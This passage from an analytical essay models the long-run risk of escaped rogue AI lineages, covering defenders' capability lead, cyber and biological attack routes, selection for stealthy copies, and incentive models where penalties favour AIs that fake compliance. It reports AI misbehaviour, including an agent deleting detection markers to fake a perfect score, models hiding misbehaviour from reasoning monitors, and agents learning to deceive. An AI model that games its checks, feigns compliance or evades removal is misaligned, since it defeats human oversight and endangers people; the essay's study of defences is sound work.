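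In the first row, defenders eventually fail even if both sides improve enormously, because the gap between them never changes. If the defenders' lead grows steadily and the number of attempts per year stays constant, the total hazard is finite. If the lead grows by g units a year and attempts grow by a fraction a each year, the total hazard is finite only if 10^g is greater than 1 + a. For a lead that grows by 0.1 units a year, this means attempts must grow by less than about 26% a year.

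Attempts might well grow faster than that while the number of AI agents is rising quickly, but not forever, because agents need computers to run on. If attempts grew by 30% a year for fifty years and then levelled off, the total hazard would be about 0.15 and the defenders would have an 86% chance of never failing.

These results depend on the exponential assumption. If doubling the lead only halves the chance that a rogue AI exceeds the threshold, a steadily growing lead makes the hazard rate fall roughly as 1/t, which is too slow to avoid eventual failure. If doubling the lead cuts the chance to a quarter, the total hazard over all time is finite again.

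Some dangers may not depend on the defenders' lead. An employee could help even a fairly weak rogue AI by deliberately giving it access to a data centre. If such routes add a fixed risk each year, a larger lead won't reduce that risk.

### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

*Open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights, are an obvious source of rogue lineages because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer can't withdraw such a model after release. It treats the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

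In late 2026 that time is months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days earlier a public closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Several other major releases since 2024 lagged by roughly two to six months.

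Tests of hacking ability give similar or somewhat longer lags. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October and estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones but 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

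None of this shows a clearly growing lead. But a constant lag in months can mean either a constant or a growing lead, depending on how we measure ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human. Since 2024, the length of tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models are about 5.7 months behind.

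The best models can therefore manage tasks about twice as long as the best open ones. If both trends continue, the ratio will stay at two, but the difference will grow from one hour to ten hours and then a hundred. Nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophic escape depends more on the ratio or on the difference. If it depends on the ratio, the chance will stay constant and failure is eventually certain. If it depends on the difference, the best models' lead is growing exponentially.

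The lag is also not evidence about rogue AIs that come from inside a leading company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running unreleased research models, so they may have been more capable than any model available to outside defenders.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A better model raises the escape threshold only if defenders use it to change something. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. In the paper's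 simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software projects, but the company's staff had time to review only about 6,000.

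Repairs have been much slower. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 candidate flaws by early November and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since September but only 15 fixes.

These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked them against Anthropic's own data and concluded that only part of the criticism held up. The ledger covers open-source software, which is public code that volunteers often maintain, so it omits the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Many of the candidate flaws were also still unconfirmed. Still, people can't yet check and repair flaws nearly as fast as AI finds them.

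AI-written repairs would help if they were good. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every known attack without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Six cases are a small sample, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. But fixing flaws is likely to remain harder than finding them in one respect, because a fix has to leave the rest of the program working.

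A security fix can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish fixes before users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to work out how to attack people who had not yet updated.

The escape threshold depends on the easiest route that remains open, not on how many flaws defenders have fixed. If defenders have the better AI, they will usually find a flaw before rogue AIs can, and the lag is roughly how long they have to fix it. If only the best models can find a flaw today, an open-weight model may be able to find it four to seven months from now. Defenders stay ahead only if they fix such flaws within that time, so taking a year is too slow.

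Some organisations will find this very hard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

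The backlog may be temporary. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders strongly. He expects developers to run AI bug-finders on their code before they release it, so that attackers with similar tools find nothing left to exploit. He thinks bugs will persist where human intentions are hard to specify and where security isn't critical, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

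### Biology and physical attack

Defenders can send a software update around the world in days, but they can't upgrade buildings or human immune systems that quickly. A rogue AI that could not gain control through computers might use a pandemic or armed robots instead.

Buterin thinks people can defend themselves against pandemics too. He suggests that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient now passes to 15 others would die out, as a rogue lineage does when its R is below 1.

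The three effects multiply only if nearly everyone has all three protections, and someone would have to install the equipment in buildings worldwide. An engineered disease might also spread faster than any natural one. Buterin concedes that his arguments about biology don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). But he thinks neither could give an AI a sudden, complete victory.

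Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) are more worried in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They rate biology as strongly favouring attackers today, though they call their ratings speculative. They also argue that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any single domain where winning is enough for a takeover.

The hazard model gives the same result, because the risks from separate routes add up. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic escape through computers starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and falls by 21% a year, while the risk through biology stays at 1 in 10,000 a year. After about ten years, the biological risk is larger. The computer route adds 0.005 to the total hazard over all time, but the biological route adds 0.1 every thousand years, so failure eventually becomes certain.

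Defenders can sometimes make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. A rogue AI starts without a laboratory, so to make a disease it would have to order genetic material, trick or pay people to help, or take over automated equipment. Suppliers can screen orders, and secure computers can keep intruders out of the equipment. As long as these barriers last, a disease with no good defence adds little risk.

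### The argument between Buterin and his critics

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI takes control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

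He named three conditions for success. Local authorities must run physical security without depending on the leading AI, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. To meet the third, he wanted everyone to have a personal AI loyal to them. He also preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could seize a central system for hunting rogue AIs and turn it against people.

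Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology. But he thought the strongest AIs might all be misaligned, and that aligned AIs six months behind would probably lose to them. He would feel more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than that. He also thought that hunting down attackers is sometimes the only practical option, just as societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

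Other commenters on Kokotajlo's post questioned whether the defences would exist. Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so they could simply fail to produce any defence that would stop them. He added that having more companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI. Tom Davidson was more optimistic than Kokotajlo about a six-month gap, because building physical infrastructure takes years for everyone, including an AI trying to take over.

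Much of this dispute is about what happens if the strongest AIs are disloyal. The argument from cumulative risk assumes that the defenders are loyal, and if they also have the strongest AIs, Kokotajlo's reasoning favors them. If a six-month lead is usually decisive, it should be decisive against rogue AIs six months behind. Kokotajlo thought the world might tolerate misaligned AIs if they were weaker than the aligned ones.

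If Davidson is right that a six-month lead matters little because physical projects take years, defenders with that lead would have too little time to refit the world's buildings before rogue AIs can design a new disease. A lead of a few months is probably more useful for defending software than for protecting people from disease.

The exchange also dealt with a single crisis over a few years, while policing rogue AI has to continue indefinitely. Buterin argued that even a good chance of partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking. The same risk might not deter a rogue lineage that expects defenders to delete it anyway.

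### What defenders are allowed to do

Capable defenders may still lack permission to act. Otto and SammyDMartin consider a world where several groups have very powerful AI, some of it aligned and some not. The aligned AIs answer to people who must obey the law, while a rogue AI can steal money, break into computers and deceive people whenever that helps it.

Aligned defenders can be compared to existing institutions. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights to act on anyone else's. Police can act only once someone has broken the law, and only within their own country. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the other country might treat that as an act of war. Defenders can lawfully shut down a dangerous AI if its owner consents, but some owners will refuse because they think their AI is harmless, and others may want it to take over.

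National borders are probably the biggest of these obstacles to policing escaped AIs. A rogue lineage has no lawful owner whose consent defenders need, and it will usually have broken some law by stealing passwords or computing time. But its copies may be running in a country whose government doesn't believe the warning or distrusts whoever sends it. These legal obstacles don't shrink as AI improves. They may give even a weak rogue AI somewhere to survive, although it would still need a way to cause a catastrophe.

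Lawful defenders also have advantages. They can raise money openly, hire people, work with the authorities and ask for public trust. Governments could give them more powers, though Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten citizens. A sceptical forum post, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, argues that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into speeding up defensive technology and too little into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate risks and deal with threats.

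### When there is nothing left to invent

If physics limits what anyone can build, technological progress must eventually slow to almost nothing. Bostrom calls this stage *technological maturity*, when a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. New inventions would then neither raise the escape threshold nor strengthen rogue AIs.

The optimistic view is that the risk would then be very low. Defenders would know every possible kind of attack and could prepare for each one. They could also learn more from past successes, because rogue AIs would no longer be improving. The risk could stay high only if some attack had no defence, or had one that cost more than anyone would pay.

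If the best AI models stopped improving, the defenders' lead would be more likely to stop growing than to disappear. Open-weight models stay a few months behind only because the best models keep improving, so they would probably catch up before long. A rogue lineage could then run software as good as the defenders' own. But the defenders would still have secure infrastructure, control over the supply of chips, and billions of computers, while an escaped AI might have only a few stolen machines.

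If the defenders' lead stops growing, failure is eventually certain, but it may take an extremely long time. Suppose the lead in the model grows by 0.1 units a year for 70 years, from 7 to 14, and then stays there. With 10,000 attempts a year, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10 billion, and the defenders would have about a 90% chance of lasting another billion years.

This number depends heavily on the exponential assumption and shouldn't give anyone much confidence. It requires defenders to stop all but one in 100 trillion attempts, and any weakness shared by all their safeguards could easily pose a greater risk than that.

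The risk could also keep falling after maturity, because defenders could go on adding safeguards of kinds they already know how to build. Sandberg and Armstrong's result implies that they could add these slowly if the safeguards failed independently. But independence might be harder to maintain once everyone knows the best design for each safeguard, because if every country installed that design, an attack that defeated it in one country would work in all of them.

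## Does policing breed AIs that are harder to catch?

Policing itself can also shrink the defenders' lead. Defenders remove the copies they can find, which leaves the hard-to-find copies to reproduce. If their descendants resemble them, the population becomes harder to find.

Suppose a rogue population has 9,990 conspicuous copies and 10 stealthy ones. Each month every copy makes one new copy, and then defenders remove 95% of the conspicuous copies and 40% of the stealthy ones. The conspicuous group shrinks to a tenth of its size every month, while the stealthy group grows by 20%. Suppose also that a stealthy copy is a thousand times as likely to cause a catastrophic escape, because it has longer to prepare.

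| Time | Conspicuous copies | Stealthy copies | Copies removed that month | Hazard rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,990 | 10 | – | 1 |
| Month 1 | 999 | 12 | 18,989 | 0.65 |
| Month 4 | 1 | 21 | 33 | 1.04 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 89 | 59 | 4.5 |
| Month 24 | 0 | 795 | 530 | 40 |

After four months the hazard rate is already back where it started, although the population has fallen by 99.8% and defenders would probably think they had nearly won. After two years the hazard rate is forty times higher, even though the population is still 92% smaller than at the start.

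In this example, removing 99% of the conspicuous copies instead of 95% would make no difference in the long run, but removing 55% of the stealthy copies instead of 40% would make both groups die out. Defenders therefore have to push the reproduction number below 1 even for the variant they are worst at finding. An average over all variants can hide a failure to do this.

Hendrycks described a similar pressure among AIs that companies use legally. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it.

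### Penalties and pretence

Lo and Zhao worked out when penalties favour good behaviour and when they favour faking it. Their model covers AI systems that people still largely control by deciding which ones to deploy, fund and copy. A generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

An AI that nothing holds back leaves m successors in the next generation. If people judge it to be self-directed, meaning that it works only for its own replication, they cut its successors by a fraction π, the penalty. They misjudge a fraction ε of systems. The model has four types of AI:

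- Self-directed AIs make no effort to help people or to hide, so they usually incur the penalty.
- Compliant AIs spend a fraction c of their resources on helping people and incur the penalty only by mistake.
- Display AIs are also self-directed, but they spend a fraction c_D on looking compliant and never incur the penalty.
- Escape AIs spend a fraction c_E on replicating outside the channels that people control, and they never incur it either.

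In Lo and Zhao's example, helping people reduces a system's successors by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, and escaping reduces them by 20%. People misjudge 10% of systems. The table shows each type's successors as a share of m at three levels of penalty.

| Type | Successors per copy | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | m × (1 − (1 − ε)π) | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
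| Compliant | m × (1 − c) × (1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | m × (1 − c_D) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | m × (1 − c_E) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The type with the most successors eventually dominates. Compliance beats self-direction when 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) > 1 − 0.9π, which means a penalty π above about 0.12. It beats display when 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) > 0.85, which means a penalty below about 0.56. Genuine compliance therefore wins only between these two values. A harsher penalty also reduces the successors of compliant AIs, because people sometimes punish them by mistake, but it does not reduce those of AIs that only display compliance.

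The same formulas show that defenders gain more from evaluating systems accurately and making pretence a greater handicap than from punishing more harshly. If people misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliant systems would outcompete pretenders at any penalty above about 0.11, up to and including a total ban on replication. If pretending reduced a system's replication by 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would make compliance the better strategy. And if pretending reduced replication less than helping did, compliant systems would lose even if people never misjudged an honest one.

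*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a related model in which AIs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. If people reward both ability and successful deception of the evaluators, the population evolves towards the highest reachable level of both. This result requires that rewards have an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of leaving an exact copy that only ever copies itself. Honest AIs have no advantage in this model because deception does not reduce ability, whereas honesty can win in Lo and Zhao's model because pretending carries a penalty.

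Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. The same reasoning applies to the defenders' own AIs, because choosing monitoring systems by how trustworthy they seem to their supervisors could gradually breed disloyal ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AIs learn concealment under pressure. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), describes a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that researchers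 used to detect when agents had made up tool results.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) let language-model agents refine their strategies over several generations of a competitive task. When the rules allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as its lies became more frequent and more intense. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and it also deceived more often. The results show that agents easily learn to deceive when it helps them win. Nobody was trying to delete these agents, so the experiment did not test how well they would hide from defenders.

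Selection between whole types of AI can be much slower than learning. In Lo and Zhao's example, display AIs outgrow compliant ones by only about 3.8% per generation when the penalty is 90%. Starting from one display AI for every thousand compliant ones, they would need about 186 generations to equal them in number, which would take at least 46 years of ordinary AI development. A rogue lineage that copied itself daily would complete 186 generations in about six months.

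The model fits the policing of rogue lineages only loosely. Its types are fixed, so an AI cannot start out compliant and later decide to pretend. Penalties reduce reproduction instead of ending it, and defenders never catch a display or escape AI, however long they look. Catching some of them could change the result. For example, if an unhindered AI leaves 1.5 successors per generation, the number of escape AIs grows by 20% per generation, but it would shrink if defenders removed more than a sixth of them each generation. Nobody has measured the costs and error rates, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

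### When enforcement lapses

If people stop penalising self-directed AIs, compliance only puts an AI at a disadvantage unless people reward it in some other way. Suppose compliant AIs leave 5% fewer successors and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully compliant AIs to self-directed ones then falls to about 0.95^50, or 8%, of its starting value. If harsh penalties had already favoured display AIs, the population would have been self-directed all along, with no further evolution needed, and this would become obvious once pretending to comply no longer helped them. Lo and Zhao compare this to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, but in their version no AI has to plan anything.

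Lo and Zhao think good behaviour can outlast penalties if AIs still need human help. The copies in a lineage share weights and hardware, so one failure can disable many of them at once. If people repair helpful AIs first, helpfulness works like insurance, and selection can favour it even though it is a disadvantage in normal times. But this gives people little influence over a rogue lineage that can repair itself.

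The erosion can also be slow enough to mislead people. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people ended the penalties but kept favouring helpful AIs when making repairs. AIs still behaved helpfully at least 87% of the time on average during the first human generation, but this fell to between 20% and 48% in the long run. It took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People who relaxed enforcement could therefore see decades of good behaviour and conclude that they had never needed enforcement.

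Training can undo good conduct within a single AI as well. In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), an agent learns from human rewards when to put a rule of conduct ahead of its task. Later training that rewards only the task reverses this learning. The longer the agent has learned from people, the more task-only training the reversal takes, though the agent can start breaking the rule well before the reversal is complete. This kind of training can't remove a prohibition built into the agent, but people also can't correct that prohibition through experience if it turns out to be mistaken.

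### Who keeps paying for enforcement?

Policing rogue AI is a *public good*, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Suppose there are a hundred equal countries, and each can spend $10 billion a year on policing that prevents $50 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across all of them. Each contribution produces a net gain of $40 billion for the group, but the country that pays gets back only $500 million, so each would prefer to leave the job to the others.

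In Lo and Zhao's model of the same problem, some people check how an AI has behaved before helping it, and others help any AI. Checking uses resources, so if everyone shares equally in the benefits of well-behaved AI, the people who check always do worse than those who don't, and checking eventually disappears. If checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. When few people check, AIs gain nothing by behaving well, so the checkers get no benefit from checking.

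In this model, people inherit their habits, and the habits spread through differences in population growth. That process is far too slow to describe how a government's budget changes. Lo and Zhao accept that human institutions could change the outcome. But companies and governments can also abandon a costly habit by copying rivals that have done better without it, which could take only a few years.

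Enforcement also requires people who can manage without the AIs they are policing. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent of AI lowers people's growth in normal times but protects them when AI systems fail. The share of people for whom independence is worthwhile is the chance of such a failure in each human generation divided by the reduction in growth. If the chance is 3% and the reduction is 30%, the share is 10%. If the penalty people can impose is proportional to that share, it can be at most 10%, below the 12% needed for compliance in the earlier example. The rarer failures become, the fewer people stay independent. A policing regime that prevented nearly every visible failure could therefore lose the skills it depends on.

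Bostrom raised the free-rider problem in 2004, when he considered how to keep worthwhile kinds of mind from dying out. A million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each would spend their money on something else, knowing their own contribution hardly mattered. This was one of his reasons for doubting that markets could control evolution, and for thinking that only a singleton could.

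### Variants and survivors

Selection can act only on variants that exist, so defenders would be safer if rogue AIs never varied. Bostrom expected error-correcting codes to nearly eliminate copying errors in self-copying machines. He also suggested encrypting the machines' control systems so that almost any random change would destroy them, making them "evolution-proof".

Defenders can build such protections into authorised AIs, but not into a rogue lineage, which does its own copying. A rogue AI might still adopt them, because if it wants its copies to share its goals, it has good reason to check that they are exact. It might even use what Bostrom called a safety pact, in which a trusted copy can reverse any change that the original would not have approved. Such a lineage would be a fixed target for defenders, but it would have to give up much of what it could learn.

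Exact copying would not stop all variation, since new variants also arise through learning and recombination, as Bostrom pointed out. It also would not help if the original population already contained a few unwanted variants, as in the example with ten stealthy copies.

Defenders have more control over the number of survivors. A lineage that they remove completely has no descendants to adapt, so the risk is that an evasive variant appears before they finish. Biologists call it *evolutionary rescue* when a shrinking population adapts in time to avoid extinction.

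Suppose defenders discover N copies, none of them evasive, and from then on each copy leaves R successors on average, where R is below 1. The lineage will make N × R/(1 − R) more copies before it dies out. Suppose also that one new copy in 10,000 is an evasive variant, and each variant has an 80% chance of becoming established.

| Copies when discovered | R during removal | Further copies made | Chance that an evasive variant gets established |
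|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 90,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8% |

Weak enforcement is dangerous here because it shrinks the lineage slowly, giving it time to produce a copy that can evade enforcement. Harsh enforcement works much better. Harsh penalties backfire in Lo and Zhao's model because they hurt compliant AIs that people have misjudged, which doesn't happen when the deleted copy is certainly rogue.

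Even quick removal only partly solves the problem if new lineages keep arising. If each lineage has a 0.8% chance of establishing an evasive variant, this would happen about once in every 125 lineages. Defenders would have to keep lowering that chance, by finding lineages earlier or removing them faster, to stop the risk from adding up to certain failure.

### Adaptation by design

An intelligent AI can work out why other rogue AIs got caught and change its own behaviour, rather than wait for a variant that happens to evade capture. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao compare the speed of three kinds of evolution after the environment changes. In their main example, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Under natural selection alone, the population adapts only as the descendants of these few take over. With inherited learning, the others also close 10% of their remaining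 gap to the best behaviour in each generation and pass the improvement on. In "agent-directed" evolution, each generation of agents also tries out variants of itself and keeps the best one.

| Kind of evolution | Generations to remove 99% of the disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| With inherited learning | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

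Natural selection takes longer if well-adapted individuals are rarer at the start, but the other two kinds hardly slow down. This weakens the case for relying on complete removal. Defenders who delete every stealthy copy can delay natural selection for a long time, but a new lineage could still design a way to hide, perhaps after reading a published account of how an earlier lineage failed.

Design has its own weakness, because it depends on knowing what to aim for. Lo and Zhao show that if an agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, more searching only leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner. A rogue AI would need to know what gives it away, and defenders may delete the copies they catch before those copies can tell the others. Defenders can make this harder to learn by keeping some detection methods secret and changing them often. But secrecy conflicts with the open reporting of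 near misses, which defenders also learn from.

Selective breeding can also help defenders. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that natural selection does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People can breed authorised AIs for honesty, much as they bred tame animals, but they don't control how rogue AIs reproduce. Breeding therefore helps defenders mainly by giving them better AIs of their own, which could invent new detection methods faster than rogue AIs learn to evade the old ones.

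## Why might permanent policing need a single world authority?

A country that breeds honest AIs and removes rogue ones still has to live alongside countries that may do neither. In 2004 Bostrom argued that this would eventually defeat any local attempt to control evolution. He wanted to protect conscious beings that enjoy their lives, which he called "eudaemonic" agents, from more efficient competitors. His argument can be set out in four steps:

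1. A power can control which kinds of agent multiply within its borders, for example by taxing some and banning others, but this makes it less productive than it could be.
2. Rival powers without such controls therefore grow faster.
3. Selection, which the restrained power had suppressed at home, now acts between powers. Restrained powers shrink in importance, die out or abandon their restraint.
4. Only a world order with no outside competitors can avoid this, because no rival can punish it for being less productive.

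Suppose two powers start with equal economies. One restrains its AIs and grows by 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 3%. After a century the restrained power has 27% of their combined output, and after 500 years it has less than 1%. Its economy has grown about 20,000-fold by then, so it has declined only in relative terms. Bostrom distinguished this relative decline from losing everything to competitors, but he doubted that a power declining this way could hold them off forever.

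If the two economies instead grew by 20% and 30% a year, the restrained power would fall to the same share much sooner, in about 61 years. Bostrom added that powers might relax their controls before they had lost anything, because they could foresee falling behind.

### Does restraint make a power weaker?

Bostrom made an exception for controls that maximise a power's productivity. Protecting eudaemonic agents could not qualify, because he assumed they were less efficient. Removing rogue AIs might qualify, because a rogue lineage steals computing time, passwords and money, so a country that removes it will often be better off.

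In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made a similar point about surveillance of people who might use new technology for mass destruction. He calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He thought the monitoring would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Prevention probably costs more than removal. A government that requires long safety tests, forbids open-weight models or limits what AI agents may do will slow down its own companies. Other countries benefit from these rules without slowing down theirs.

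Even so, permanent restraint need not leave a country further and further behind. If safety tests delay every new model by three months and the economy grows by 3% a year, the careful country's economy stays about 0.7% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If AI made economies double every year, the same delay would leave it about 16% smaller, which is a serious handicap but not a growing one. The careful country's share of the world economy would shrink towards zero only if restraint permanently lowered its growth rate.

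A power racing its rivals to claim space can't postpone policing until the race is over, because a rogue AI might escape in the meantime. It can postpone some ideals that would slow its expansion. If it wanted to fill distant planets with happy minds, for example, it could expand as fast as its rivals and create those minds once there was nothing left to claim.

Slower growth also might not lead to defeat, since a slower power can defend itself or find allies. Natural selection works most reliably in large populations, but only a few powers lead in AI, and luck or geography may affect them more than a small difference in growth. Lax rules could still spread without conquest, because governments copy policies that seem to succeed elsewhere.

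Bostrom suggested that advanced beings might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by using technology to scan minds and control motives. If war broke out, eudaemonic agents in the winning alliance could then be safe for good. He thought creating a singleton directly would be less wasteful and less risky, and he counted the winning alliance as a kind of singleton too.

### Slow competition and sudden escapes

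In his 2004 essay, Bostrom listed self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the dangers that could end the human world quickly, then asked readers to suppose that no such disaster happened. His argument concerns slow competition, where a lax power is dangerous because it outgrows the others, so it doesn't directly apply to a catastrophic escape. An escape could begin in a lax country that never outgrows anyone, and it could ruin careful countries that had kept up economically.

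Competition between countries could gradually weaken their willingness to police, making escapes more likely. Suppose ten countries each start with a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of a catastrophic escape, and competitive pressure doubles each country's risk every 20 years. The yearly risk for the world rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 300 after a century. The chance of a catastrophe during that century is more than 8%, compared with 1% if each country's risk had stayed the same.

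### The weakest territory

A more direct argument for a single authority is that policing has to cover the whole world. If an escape from any territory would be a catastrophe for everyone, the risks from all territories add up. Suppose nine territories each have a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and a tenth has a risk of 1 in 100. The tenth accounts for more than 99% of the total risk.

| Change | World's yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
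|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01% | 36% | 0.004% |
| The nine careful territories reduce their risk to zero | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| The lax territory cuts its risk to 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | 90% | 34% |
| The lax territory matches the others | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If one of ten territories polices poorly, raising it to ordinary competence makes the world about a hundred times safer, while perfecting policing in the other nine achieves almost nothing. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2019 about a biological weapon that a single person could make and that could kill billions. He wrote that it would be unacceptable "if even a single state fails" to put reliable controls in place. He compared such a state, however well governed in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

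In the table, the 1 in 100 is the chance of a catastrophic escape, which also depends on defences elsewhere. If it were instead only the chance that a rogue lineage gets established in the lax territory, and the rest of the world stopped 999 out of every 1,000 such lineages, the lax territory would add only 1 in 100,000 to the world's yearly risk, the same as each of the others. Strong defences elsewhere can therefore make up for lax policing in one territory. Otto and SammyDMartin also think that if AI gives defenders a decisive advantage in the most important domains, the world may rely less on global measures that are hard to agree on, such as pauses in AI development.

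The risk from a lax territory also depends on its computing hardware. A country with a large, badly guarded data centre could host far more copies of a large model than one with few AI chips. But even a small refuge could keep sending copies to other territories indefinitely. Suppose a lineage can sustain itself in one lax territory but has a reproduction number of 0.5 in the nine careful ones, where it would die out without new arrivals. If the refuge sends out ten copies per generation, the nine careful territories will have about 20 rogue copies between them on average, however long they keep removing them.

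Ten governments that each chose to meet the 1 in 100,000 standard would be as safe as ten that were forced to, so this arithmetic doesn't require a world government. But every government has to meet the standard every year. If each independently does so in 99 years out of 100, ten governments will all succeed in about 90% of years, but 200 governments will all succeed in only about 13%.

Bostrom saw the danger from reluctant states as a reason to favour a global institution that could compel them, though he did not judge whether this reason outweighs those against. He doubted that voluntary cooperation would come in time. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades but agreed to only limited disarmament. Negotiating an agreement can also take decades, and he thought a new technology might give the world only hours or days to respond. The incidents of 2026 have given governments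 more warning than that about rogue AI, though they may not act on it.

### Many owners of powerful AI

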